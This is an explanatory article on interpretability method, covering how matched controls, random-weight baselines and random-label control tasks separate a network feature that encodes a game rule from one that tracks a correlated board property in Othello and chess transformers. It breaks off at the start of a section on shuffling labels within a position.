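# Matched controls for testing whether a learned feature encodes a rule or a correlated board property

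## Learned features, board properties and rules

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Much of its evidence is that some part of the network is active when a certain fact about the input holds and inactive when it does not. Board games suit this work because a short program can compute the facts exactly. If part of a game-playing network is active at legal moves and inactive at illegal ones, it may encode the rule that makes a move legal, or it may track something simpler that tends to occur with legal moves. Researchers use matched controls to distinguish these possibilities. They repeat the measurement on another property, position or part of the network that is about as frequent as the original and about as strongly correlated with the variable of interest, then check whether the original still gives a stronger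 result.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes its input in layers, and the numbers that a layer produces are its activations. The two networks described below are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each item (token) of its input. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. The vector has 512 entries in both networks. A learned feature is a direction, a neuron or a sparse-autoencoder latent whose activity varies with some property of the input. A direction here is a fixed weighting of the vector's entries.

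Probes are the older way of finding such features. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the procedure: run the network on many inputs, store the activations at one layer, label every input with the property of interest, and train a small separate classifier to predict the label from the activations. The network itself stays fixed. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

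where $x$ is the activation vector, $W$ holds one row of weights for each possible label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Each row of $W$ is a direction in activation space, so a successful linear probe also supplies a candidate feature. The researcher has to name the property in advance, though, and Belinkov counts this among the method's limitations.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few pieces:

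$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is a fixed direction of length one, $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is the activity of latent $i$ on this input, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total activity, which leaves most latents at zero on any one input. There are usually many more latents than entries in the vector. For example, the autoencoders in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) have 8,192 latents for 512 entries. Researchers work out what each latent responds to after training. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes one latent in a chess network that is active when the player to move has a knight on f3, and another that is active when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board.

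### Two networks trained on lists of moves

Othello is a game for two players on an 8×8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs stand in the centre at the start, and Black moves first. Cao and colleagues divide the rules for a legal move into three conditions:

1. The square is empty.
2. The new disc flanks at least one opposing disc. Along some row, column or diagonal, an unbroken run of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player who is moving. The flanked discs then change colour.
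3. It is that player's turn. A player who cannot flank anything is skipped.

OthelloGPT is a transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained on 20 million games of random legal play. Its input is only a list of moves, without the board, the colours or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. Memory of past games does not explain this. When Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and retrained the network, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

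Probes showed that the network's activations encode the state of the board. At first this seemed to require nonlinear probes, because linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty never got below 20% error. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player to move, and the accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The network was the same, so the improvement came from the choice of labels.

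The chess counterpart is Karvonen's (2024) *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He trained transformers of 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from Lichess, given in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") one character at a time. The larger network makes legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe on its activations classifies each square into 13 states (empty, or one of six piece types in either colour) with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe on the same network with random weights.

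### Measuring how well two yes-or-no facts agree

A board property is a yes-or-no fact that code can compute from a position, such as "there is a knight on f3". A rule label is also a yes-or-no variable, but it records whether a rule's condition holds, such as "a disc on C5 would flank something".

The opening position of Othello is small enough to work through by hand. Black has four legal moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4 (letters name rows, numbers name columns). A simpler property that tends to accompany flanking is adjacency, which means that an opponent's disc lies next to the square, diagonals included. Ten empty squares are adjacent to a white disc: the four legal moves and C4, C6, D3, E6, F3 and F5. The 60 empty squares can serve as 60 cases. A real study would more often use thousands of positions as cases, but the arithmetic is the same.

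- The base rate of a property is the share of cases in which it holds. For flanking it is 4 in 60, or 7%, and for adjacency 10 in 60, or 17%. For a latent the corresponding term is firing rate.
- Phi is the correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no variables. If $n_{11}$ counts the cases where both hold, $n_{00}$ those where neither does, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ those where only one does, then phi is $n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}$ divided by the square root of the product of the four totals (yes and no for each variable). Between flanking and adjacency it is $(4 \times 50 - 0 \times 6)/\sqrt{4 \times 56 \times 10 \times 50}$, or 0.60.
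- F1 scores a detector by the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right) and its recall (the share of true cases that it finds). Adjacency as a detector of flanking has precision 0.4 and recall 1, so its F1 is 0.57.
- AUROC is the probability that a random case where the label holds gets a higher score than a random case where it does not, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5. A score that is 1 for adjacent squares and 0 for all others reaches 0.95 on flanking.

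A feature that tracks adjacency and carries no further information about flanking has an AUROC of 0.95 for the flanking rule and classifies 54 of 60 squares correctly. Most of that success comes from the 50 squares where neither property holds. F1 ignores those squares and is much lower. These figures come from a single position and will differ later in the game.

Latents have graded activity, so computing F1 requires a cut-off. Karvonen and colleagues count a latent as "on" when its activity exceeds a given fraction of its recorded maximum, and try fractions from 0 to 0.9.

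### Specific to the rule, compared with what?

It would be convenient if a rule were a different kind of thing from a board property, so that a feature could encode one or the other. It is not. In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato define a family of Othello-like games in which the rule for legal moves is a function from board states to sets of moves. Pick one square and ask, for every board, whether that square is in the set. The answer is a yes-or-no function of the board, which is just what a board property is. (Whose turn it is also enters, but a board written in terms of "mine" and "yours" already contains that.)

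The rule label is one of an enormous number of board properties. Each square can be in three states, which allows $3^{64}$ arrangements of the board, and any sample of positions covers a tiny part of them. Many other functions agree with the rule label on every position in the sample but differ from it elsewhere. Measurements on the sample cannot distinguish a feature that follows the rule from one that follows any of these functions. The claim that a feature is specific to the flanking rule is therefore untestable unless it names an alternative. For example, researchers can test whether a feature follows flanking rather than adjacency by examining squares where the two disagree.

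Most of the countless alternatives are contrived and can be ignored, but adjacency is a serious candidate because it takes little computation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that legality depends on the configuration of discs across the whole board. To check flanking, a network has to follow up to eight lines outward from the square until each one breaks, whereas checking adjacency requires only the neighbouring squares. There is also some reason to think that OthelloGPT takes shortcuts of this sort. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board state. They suggest that simpler circuits may suffice late in the game, perhaps ones that combine "empty" with something like "surrounded by my discs". This is a conjecture, but properties of this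 kind belong on the list of candidates.

The list of alternative board properties needs more than one entry, as the opening position shows. Adjacency and flanking disagree on six squares. White could flank on four of these (C4, D3, E6 and F5) if it were White's turn, and neither player could flank on C6 or F3. A feature that is active wherever either player could flank would be inactive on C6 and F3, as a true flanking feature would be, so a researcher who tested only squares of that type would wrongly conclude that it follows the rule. It would be active on the other four squares, where a true flanking feature would be inactive. A feature can therefore match flanking rather than adjacency on some of the squares where they disagree and still encode "either player could flank", so that property needs its own entry.

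The same limit applies outside games. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, studied a network trained on recordings of brain activity and compared its responses to the removal of two different frequency bands. They still found a difference after matching the two edits, but they claim only relative sensitivity under that single control, not specificity to the band. A claim of specificity always involves a feature, a rule and a list of properties controlled for, and Belinkov's complaint about naming properties in advance applies to the list as much as to the rule.

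### Three claims about a feature

Researchers who report a "rule feature" may have any of three things in mind, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the feature's activity correlates with the rule label. A probe with high accuracy or a latent with high F1 supports this claim, as do the legality probes of Cao and colleagues, which separate legal from illegal moves in OthelloGPT. The adjacency arithmetic above shows that such evidence may do little to rule out a correlated board property.

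The specificity claim adds that the feature follows the rule where the named alternatives disagree with it. To separate flanking from adjacency, the evidence has to come from squares like C6, where a move would be next to an opposing disc but would flank nothing. If the feature is active there, that is an error for a flanking feature but correct for an adjacency feature. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, among other criteria, the philosopher Harding's proposal that activations represent a property only if they could in principle misrepresent it. Researchers cannot use a count of apparent errors to determine which property a feature represents unless they have said what else it might be following.

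The use claim is that the network uses the feature to apply the rule. Probing does not establish this, because the probe is trained separately and the network may never use the information it extracts. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, makes a similar argument that information in one brain area plays no role in producing behaviour if it never becomes available to other parts of the system. To support the use claim, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activations and observing what happens to the output.

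This evidence is good for features of single squares. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square to OthelloGPT's residual stream, so that the activations described an altered board, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on that board. Across 1,000 cases in which they flipped a disc, the average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had earlier obtained similar results with a more elaborate method, even for boards that no legal game can reach. In chess, Karvonen erased a piece from the network's activations, and the share of moves that were legal on the board without that piece rose from about 41% to as much as 92%. Singh and colleagues, in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), summarise this line of work as a two-step procedure: the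 network first updates its model of the board and then uses that model to predict legal moves.

These experiments concern the contents of squares, which is the first step. A flanking feature would belong to the second step and would need its own interventions, for which correlations are a poor substitute. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observational evidence about a latent does not, in general, determine the effect of intervening on it. They also measure the gap between the two in four pairs of language model and autoencoder. Where removing a single latent changed the output, predictions from the network's gradients (its local sensitivity to small changes) gave the right direction of change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a probe.

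An intervention is not sufficient on its own either. Every legal move in Othello is next to an opposing disc, so a network could use an adjacency feature as a first filter to discard most of the empty squares on an open board. Removing that feature might well ruin the network's legal-move predictions, even though the feature does not encode flanking. The use claim requires both an intervention that changes which moves the network predicts as legal and evidence from discordant positions that the feature follows flanking.

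## How a correlated board property can pass for a rule

The scores for adjacency as a detector of flanking came from a single Othello position. A constructed example with round numbers shows more clearly how much of a score comes from the correlation and how much from the rarity of the rule.

### A feature that follows only the correlate

Take 10,000 positions. A rule's condition holds at 1,000 of them, a correlated board property also holds at 1,000, and phi between the two is 0.6. When two yes-or-no variables have the same base rate $p$, the share of positions at which both hold is

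$$p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.09 = 0.064$$

The $p^2$ term is the overlap that unrelated variables would have by chance. The other cells follow by subtraction. Each variable holds without the other at 3.6% of positions, and neither holds at 86.4%.

| | Correlate holds | Correlate does not hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule holds | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |
| Rule does not hold | 360 | 8,640 | 9,000 |
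| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Now suppose that a feature is active exactly when the correlate holds and carries no other information. As a detector of the rule, it gets these scores:

- Its accuracy is (640 + 8,640)/10,000, or 0.928.
- Its precision and recall are both 640/1,000, so its F1 is 0.64.
- Its AUROC is 0.80. For a feature that is only ever on or off, AUROC is the average of two shares: the rule positions where it is on (0.64) and the other positions where it is off (0.96).

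The accuracy is weak evidence, because a detector that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 0.90. But that detector has an F1 of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, so the feature's F1 of 0.64 and AUROC of 0.80 look like real evidence. A researcher who saw only those two figures could reasonably conclude that the feature detects the rule imperfectly.

Such a detector could produce exactly the same figures. A feature that follows the rule, but misses 36% of the positions where the rule holds and is active by mistake at 4% of the others, also has 640 hits, 360 misses and 360 false alarms. No score that uses only the feature's on-off activity and the rule label can distinguish the two features, and a larger sample would only make the estimates more precise. The two features differ at the 720 positions where the rule and the correlate disagree, because the correlate feature is always wrong about the rule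 there.

### How base rate moves the scores

When both base rates equal $p$, the correlate feature has an accuracy of $1 - 2(1-\phi)p(1-p)$, an F1 of $p + \phi(1-p)$, and an AUROC of $(1+\phi)/2$. The table keeps $\phi$ at 0.6 and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | F1 | F1 of always answering "yes" | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
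| 1% | 0.992 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.928 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.928 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Accuracy is high for very rare and very common properties, whatever the feature does. F1 rises with the base rate, and for common properties it is hardly a better guide than accuracy. If 90% of boards have the property, a detector that marks every board positive gets an F1 of 0.95. An F1 of 0.64 therefore means little without knowing what a trivial detector would get on the same property.

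AUROC does not change here, but only because the rule and the correlate are equally common. In the opening position of Othello, adjacency and flanking had this same phi but an AUROC of 0.95, because adjacency is more common than flanking and holds for every legal move. Two correlates with the same phi can therefore have very different AUROCs.

### Choosing the best of thousands of latents

Researchers usually score all of an autoencoder's thousands of latents against the label and report the best. They often try several cut-offs per latent, so 8,192 latents with ten cut-offs each make 81,920 candidate detectors. For example, *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, selects latents by their best MCC (another name for phi) over nine thresholds.

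Some of the winner's lead is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses the choice of the best of $K$ proposed changes to a language-model system. When the data used for the choice are fresh, the measured gain of the winner exceeds its true gain on average by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the fraction of a measured lead that is real, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected lead of the best of $K$ candidates, in standard deviations. For 8,192 independent, normally distributed scores, $\kappa_K$ is about 3.8. If no latent is related to the rule, $h^2$ is zero and the whole lead is due to chance. The standard deviation of phi between unrelated variables is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ independent positions, so the best latent would have a phi of about 0.38 on 100 positions and about 0.04 on 10,000.

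These figures are rough because positions from the same game resemble each other and many latents overlap, so the effective sample and the effective number of candidates are both smaller than the raw counts. Still, luck should be a minor problem in a corpus with thousands of games, except for rare properties. It is a much bigger problem in fields with small samples. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* drew repeated samples of 25 from a brain-imaging dataset. At the point in the brain where the effect in the full data was smallest, and essentially zero, the measured effect explained as much as 43% of the variance in one of these samples. The inflation shrank quickly as the samples grew.

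Using the same data to select a feature and to test it is called circular analysis, or "double dipping" (*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*). The usual remedy is to choose the latent on one set of games and score it on another. Another is to compare the chosen latent's score with the top scores from the same search on shuffled labels. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) searches all latents for the largest difference in mean activity between two groups of inputs and finds a difference of 31.55. When the search is repeated 200 times with shuffled group labels, the largest difference averages 1.43 and never reaches 31.55.

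Neither remedy helps with a correlate. The feature in the constructed example would score about 0.64 again on fresh games and easily beat the winners from shuffled labels, because its correlation with the rule is real. Selection makes this problem worse. Thousands of latents follow thousands of different facts about the game, so even if none follows the rule, a search for the highest score will pick the one that follows the closest correlate, and its score will stay about the same on new data.

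### Two metrics for chess and Othello latents

Karvonen and colleagues designed their board properties to measure autoencoder quality rather than to test claims about rules, but their results include the clearest measured cases of the problem. One group records which piece stands on which square, with 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. A second group, for chess only, covers 14 concepts chosen partly from earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. Some are simple, such as whether the player still has a queen. Others are rule labels, such as whether the player can legally move to a given square.

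Their coverage metric takes each property in turn, finds the highest F1 that any latent reaches at any cut-off, and averages these maxima over the properties:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\;\max_{t}\,\max_{i}\;F_1(i,t;\,g)$$

where $G$ is the set of properties, $i$ runs over latents and $t$ over the ten cut-offs. The same F1 that selects a latent also becomes its score, so coverage has the selection problem built in. Cao and colleagues, who reuse the metric, apply a single cut-off to all properties at once, which leaves fewer candidates for each.

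Board reconstruction is stricter. Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 games to select the latents that detect each property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds whenever at least one of its selected latents is active, and they compare the resulting board with the true one by F1. The constructed correlate has a precision of 0.64, so it would be excluded. But precision also depends on the base rate. A latent that is active only during the opening will detect "the player still has a queen" with high precision, because almost no player has lost a queen by then.

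As a baseline, they also trained autoencoders on a network with the same design and random weights. These scored much lower on piece placement. The best chess autoencoders reached a coverage of 0.48 and a reconstruction of 0.85 on the trained network, compared with 0.11 and 0.01 on the random one. (An appendix gives 0.41 and 0.67 for the trained network, without explaining the discrepancy.) In Othello the figures were 0.52 and 0.95, compared with 0.27 and 0.08. Latents that score well on piece placement evidently depend on something the network learned. The metrics are less useful for comparing autoencoders with each other. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied both metrics to the chess network and found little difference between five designs.

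### What a network with random weights can score

The baseline looks different for the other chess properties. The table gives F1 for a linear probe and for the best latent, on both the trained and random networks.

| Property | Probe, trained | Probe, random | Best latent, trained | Best latent, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
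| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Square is a legal destination | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

A network with random weights has learned nothing about chess, but its activations still depend on the length of the transcript and the characters in it, so a probe can recover some of that surface information. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the high scores to properties that correlate with move number or with patterns in the notation. Castling rights correlate with both. Both players start with the right to castle and lose it when the king moves, so it becomes rarer as the game goes on. Castling, the most common way to lose the right, appears in the transcript as the distinctive string "0-0". A probe that uses the length of the game and whether that string appears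 could plausibly reach 0.89 even if the network does not represent where the king and rooks are.

"Player can give check" needs a different explanation. The random network's best latent scores 0.52, almost as much as the trained network's 0.54. Move number is unlikely to be the cause, since the random network's probe could use it too and scored only 0.19. Base rate is a better candidate. If a check is available in about 35% of positions, a latent that is on in every position has an F1 of 0.52. With little information, a probe trained to predict the right label would mostly predict "no" and get a low F1. If this is right, the trained network's 0.54 is also mostly due to base rate, even though its probe score of 0.93 shows that the network encodes the property somewhere.

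Legal destinations matter most for claims about rules. The best latents for them average an F1 of 0.63, almost the same as the constructed correlate. The random network already reaches 0.45, and its probe reaches 0.65, presumably because the squares a player can reach in the opening are much the same from one game to the next. An F1 of 0.63 for a legal-move latent is therefore weak evidence that the latent encodes legality.

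En passant is the opposite case and shows the limit of the baseline. It is a special pawn capture, available only when an opponent's pawn has just advanced two squares and landed beside one's own. The random network scores close to zero, so surface information does not explain the trained network's 0.90. But a latent could track "an opposing pawn has just landed beside mine after a two-square advance" without tracking legality. When the capture would expose the player's own king, that description still holds but the capture is illegal. A random network cannot detect either property, so comparison with it rules out correlates available from the text but not those the trained network computes for itself.

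In language models, even comparing trained networks with random ones is often inconclusive. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders fitted to random transformers often score about as well as those fitted to trained ones, both on how well they rebuild activations and on how well automatically written descriptions fit their latents. They recommend routinely checking results against randomised baselines.

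### Pieces on their starting squares

Move number can also inflate board reconstruction scores. Early in a chess game, most of the 32 pieces are still on their starting squares. A latent that is active only near the start of the transcript therefore detects "my rook is on a1", "the opponent's king is on e8" and many similar properties with high precision, and it passes the 0.95 threshold for each of them. A few such latents can reconstruct most of an early board without tracking any moves.

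Karvonen and colleagues measured the effect with an autoencoder trained on the first layer of the chess network, where probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.52 with pieces on their starting squares included, and fell to 0.01 when those pieces were masked, or left out of the scoring. For a linear probe on the trained network, masking the starting position and the blank squares reduced F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98. A good control should, like this one, remove nearly all of the score that comes from move number and almost none of the score that comes from tracking the board.

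Masking works only for the correlate it targets. It cannot fix the castling result, because a player may castle only while the king and a rook are on their starting squares, and leaving out those positions would remove every case in which the property holds. A better control for castling rights would compare positions at the same move number, including some where the player lost the right through an ordinary king move and "0-0" never appeared. Cao and colleagues take a similar precaution in one of their Othello experiments, drawing 40 cases at each of 25 move indices. They call move index "the strongest nuisance variable" in that experiment.

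In Othello, a square outside the central four is blank exactly when its name has not yet appeared in the list of moves, so a latent can detect that it is blank without tracking the colour of any disc. A third of the 192 properties in Cao and colleagues' version of coverage concern whether a square is blank, whereas Karvonen and colleagues leave blank squares out of their Othello properties.

A recent survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cites the 0.89 for castling rights and the fall from 0.52 to 0.01 as evidence that some information is available without the intended representation of the board. Its figures and interpretation agree with the original paper. The survey also reports that probes fall below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategy concepts. The original paper gives the same count, but it lists only 14 such concepts, and the fifteenth row of its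 results is piece placement. A more important problem is the survey's remark that the gap between trained and random networks is large where the ground truth is formal. This is true of piece placement and en passant but not of "player has a queen" and "player can give check", which code defines just as exactly. The gap depends on how well surface information and base rate predict the property. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent of the starting-square mask in the language-model benchmarks they review.

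### Correlates in the network's output vectors

The correlates so far are regularities in the games, but a 2025 observation suggests that they can also appear in the network's own weights. OthelloGPT gives a move a higher score the more closely its final activations match a fixed output vector for that square. In a smaller version of the network, trained on a 6×6 board, the output vector for the corner square A1 points in much the same direction as the probe directions for three facts about the board: A1 is empty, B2 belongs to the opponent, and C3 belongs to the player.

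Together these facts make A1 a legal move, because a disc there would flank the one on B2 along the diagonal. They are correlated with the legality of A1 but not equivalent to it, because the move can also be legal along the row or the column, whatever stands on B2. It can even be legal along the same diagonal when C3 holds an opposing disc, if the player holds D4, although one of the three facts is then false.

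The alignment might mean that the network adds up a few facts about nearby squares as a simple approximation to the rule. It might also be harmless, because if the network no longer needs the board state in its last layers, it can reuse the same directions for its output without confusing the two. Either way, a researcher who treats the A1 output vector as a feature for "A1 is legal" is using a direction that overlaps with the one for the colour of the disc on B2. A convincing test would use boards where A1 is legal along its row or column and B2 does not hold an opponent's disc.

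## Random-label control tasks and what they leave untested

Probing a network with random weights shows how much of a probe's score comes from surface information in the input. It shows less about the probe's own contribution, because the probe is also trained and may learn the task with little help from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control for this problem that many probing studies still use. This control measures how well a probe can memorise, but it cannot distinguish a rule from properties correlated with it.

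### Giving every word a random label

Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging. The network is ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, and the probe uses that vector to choose one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". Many words nearly always have the same tag. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the word and recalling its usual tag, even if the vector contained nothing else about grammar. The control task measures how good the probe is at this kind of recall:

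1. Pick a random tag for every word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary). Common tags come up more often, so that the label frequencies resemble the real ones.
2. Relabel the corpus. Every occurrence of a word gets that word's random tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the new tags.
4. Subtract this probe's accuracy from the accuracy of the probe for the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

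The new tags are unrelated to grammar. A probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag, so it does no better than chance on words that never appeared in training.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
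| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer learns the random tags nearly as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, because the probe had the capacity to reach a similar figure by memorization, though this does not prove that it did. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and raises selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a popular way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably help.

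Random-label controls catch some false positives. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for an object's colour had the right answer among their top ten guesses more than 88% of the time in all six language models, but there were only about eight colours to choose from, and probes trained on random labels did about as well. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) applies the same control to a probe that reads sparse autoencoder latents instead of raw activations.

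### The objection from "Probing via Prompting"

Hewitt and Liang describe their control tasks as learnable only by the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) dispute this in *Probing via Prompting*. Their method has no separate classifier. They give the language model GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to be tagged. They keep GPT-2's weights fixed and train a prefix of 200 vectors, placed before the text, so that GPT-2 produces the tag as its next token.

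They compared this prompt probe with two ordinary probes, on pretrained GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. All figures except selectivity are accuracies in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, reset GPT-2 | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
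| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prompt probe has the worst selectivity of the three. On the reset network, however, its tagging accuracy is barely above the 12.58% that comes from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that the probe learns little by itself. The paper attributes this to control accuracy depending on the network as well as the probe. If control accuracy depended on the probe alone, resetting the network should not have lowered it, but it fell for all three probes, including from 74.48% to 7.66% for the prompt probe.

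This part of the objection is correct, and Hewitt and Liang's results support it. A probe must identify a word to predict its random tag, which is easier from some layers than others. From ELMo's first layer to its second, a linear probe's accuracy on the real tags falls by 0.6 points (97.2% to 96.6%), but its selectivity rises by 5.4 points (26.0 to 31.4), entirely because its accuracy on the random tags falls by 6 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable way to compare probes on the same activations, but comparisons between layers or networks are harder to interpret.

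The claim that the prompt probe learns little by itself is weaker. Random tags contain no grammar, so a score of 74.48% means that the trained prefix and GPT-2 together stored arbitrary tags for many words. The prefix also acts through GPT-2's layers, which means that resetting the weights damages the probe along with the representation. An external classifier remains intact, so the two probes' scores on the reset network are not directly comparable. The paper concedes that the prefix has its own parameters and could learn the task, and suggests that noise in the reset network may hinder that learning.

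### Why a correlate also earns selectivity

The dispute is about how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe and how much from the network. Whether the network encodes a rule or a correlate is a separate question. Random labels are unrelated to both the property and its correlates, so high selectivity does not show which of them the network encodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mistakenly takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

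In the constructed example with 10,000 positions, the feature that follows only the correlate (phi 0.6) has an AUROC of 0.80 for the rule. If a researcher gives each position a random label, no feature can be expected to beat 0.5 on new positions. The selectivity is therefore 0.30, which is exactly what the feature that follows the rule with occasional errors would get. When the rule and the correlate have the same base rate, the selectivity of a pure correlate is

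$$\frac{1+\phi}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{\phi}{2}$$

A perfect rule feature has a selectivity of at most 0.5, so the correlate reaches a fraction $\phi$ of the maximum. Adjacency scores even higher in the opening position of Othello, where its AUROC of 0.95 for flanking gives it a selectivity of 0.45, or 90% of the maximum.

Board games pose a further difficulty because Hewitt and Liang's control needs units that recur. A probe cannot recall a label for a word it has never seen, and complete boards seldom recur after the opening. With random labels for boards, the probe would therefore only score at chance, and subtracting that score would not measure memorisation. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, had the same problem with whole sentences and with names several words long, and used random networks as the baseline there. The alternative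 is to label a smaller unit that does recur. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, assign random labels to pairs or triples of words when the task concerns word sequences. In a board game the unit could be the last move or the move number, and that choice determines which kind of memorisation the control can detect.

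Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a clean example of the underlying problem. Let $T$ be the property of interest and $N$ a correlate, both 0 or 1, and compare the scores

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N \quad (0 < \alpha < 1)$$

Every case with $T = 1$ scores at least 1 under $s_2$, and every case with $T = 0$ scores at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1 for $T$, although $s_2$ also changes whenever $N$ does. Both are at chance on random labels, so a random-label control cannot distinguish them.

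Trained probes differ in the same way. Klein trained probes on the language model Qwen2.5-7B to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses', using data in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.998, and 65 probes were statistically equivalent to it. Changing only the person's gender in the text moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations, depending on the probe. When gender and occupation were unrelated in the training data, the average shift was small.

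Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use a correlate even when the network encodes the rule perfectly. They consider linear probes that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the correlate also separates those examples, giving it some weight moves the boundary further from them. The trained probe then uses both the rule and the correlate, even though the rule's own features would have given 100% accuracy. A probe can therefore have a perfect score and the highest possible selectivity while its direction mixes the rule with a correlate.

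Some researchers add a second control that targets a correlate directly. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data, requires both a random-label control and a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues measure what a representation adds to a specified baseline. Using word vectors that ignore context as the baseline, they found that part of speech is accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. In Othello, the baseline could be adjacency.

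### Shuffling labels within a position

Another option is to build the correlate into the control labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, do this for two language models on 25 reasoning tasks. The model first writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought). The researchers then insert the activations from one token of that chain into a second run, where the model must answer directly. They label the activations "recovering" if the second run gives the correct answer and "failed" otherwise, and train a linear probe to predict the label on new questions.

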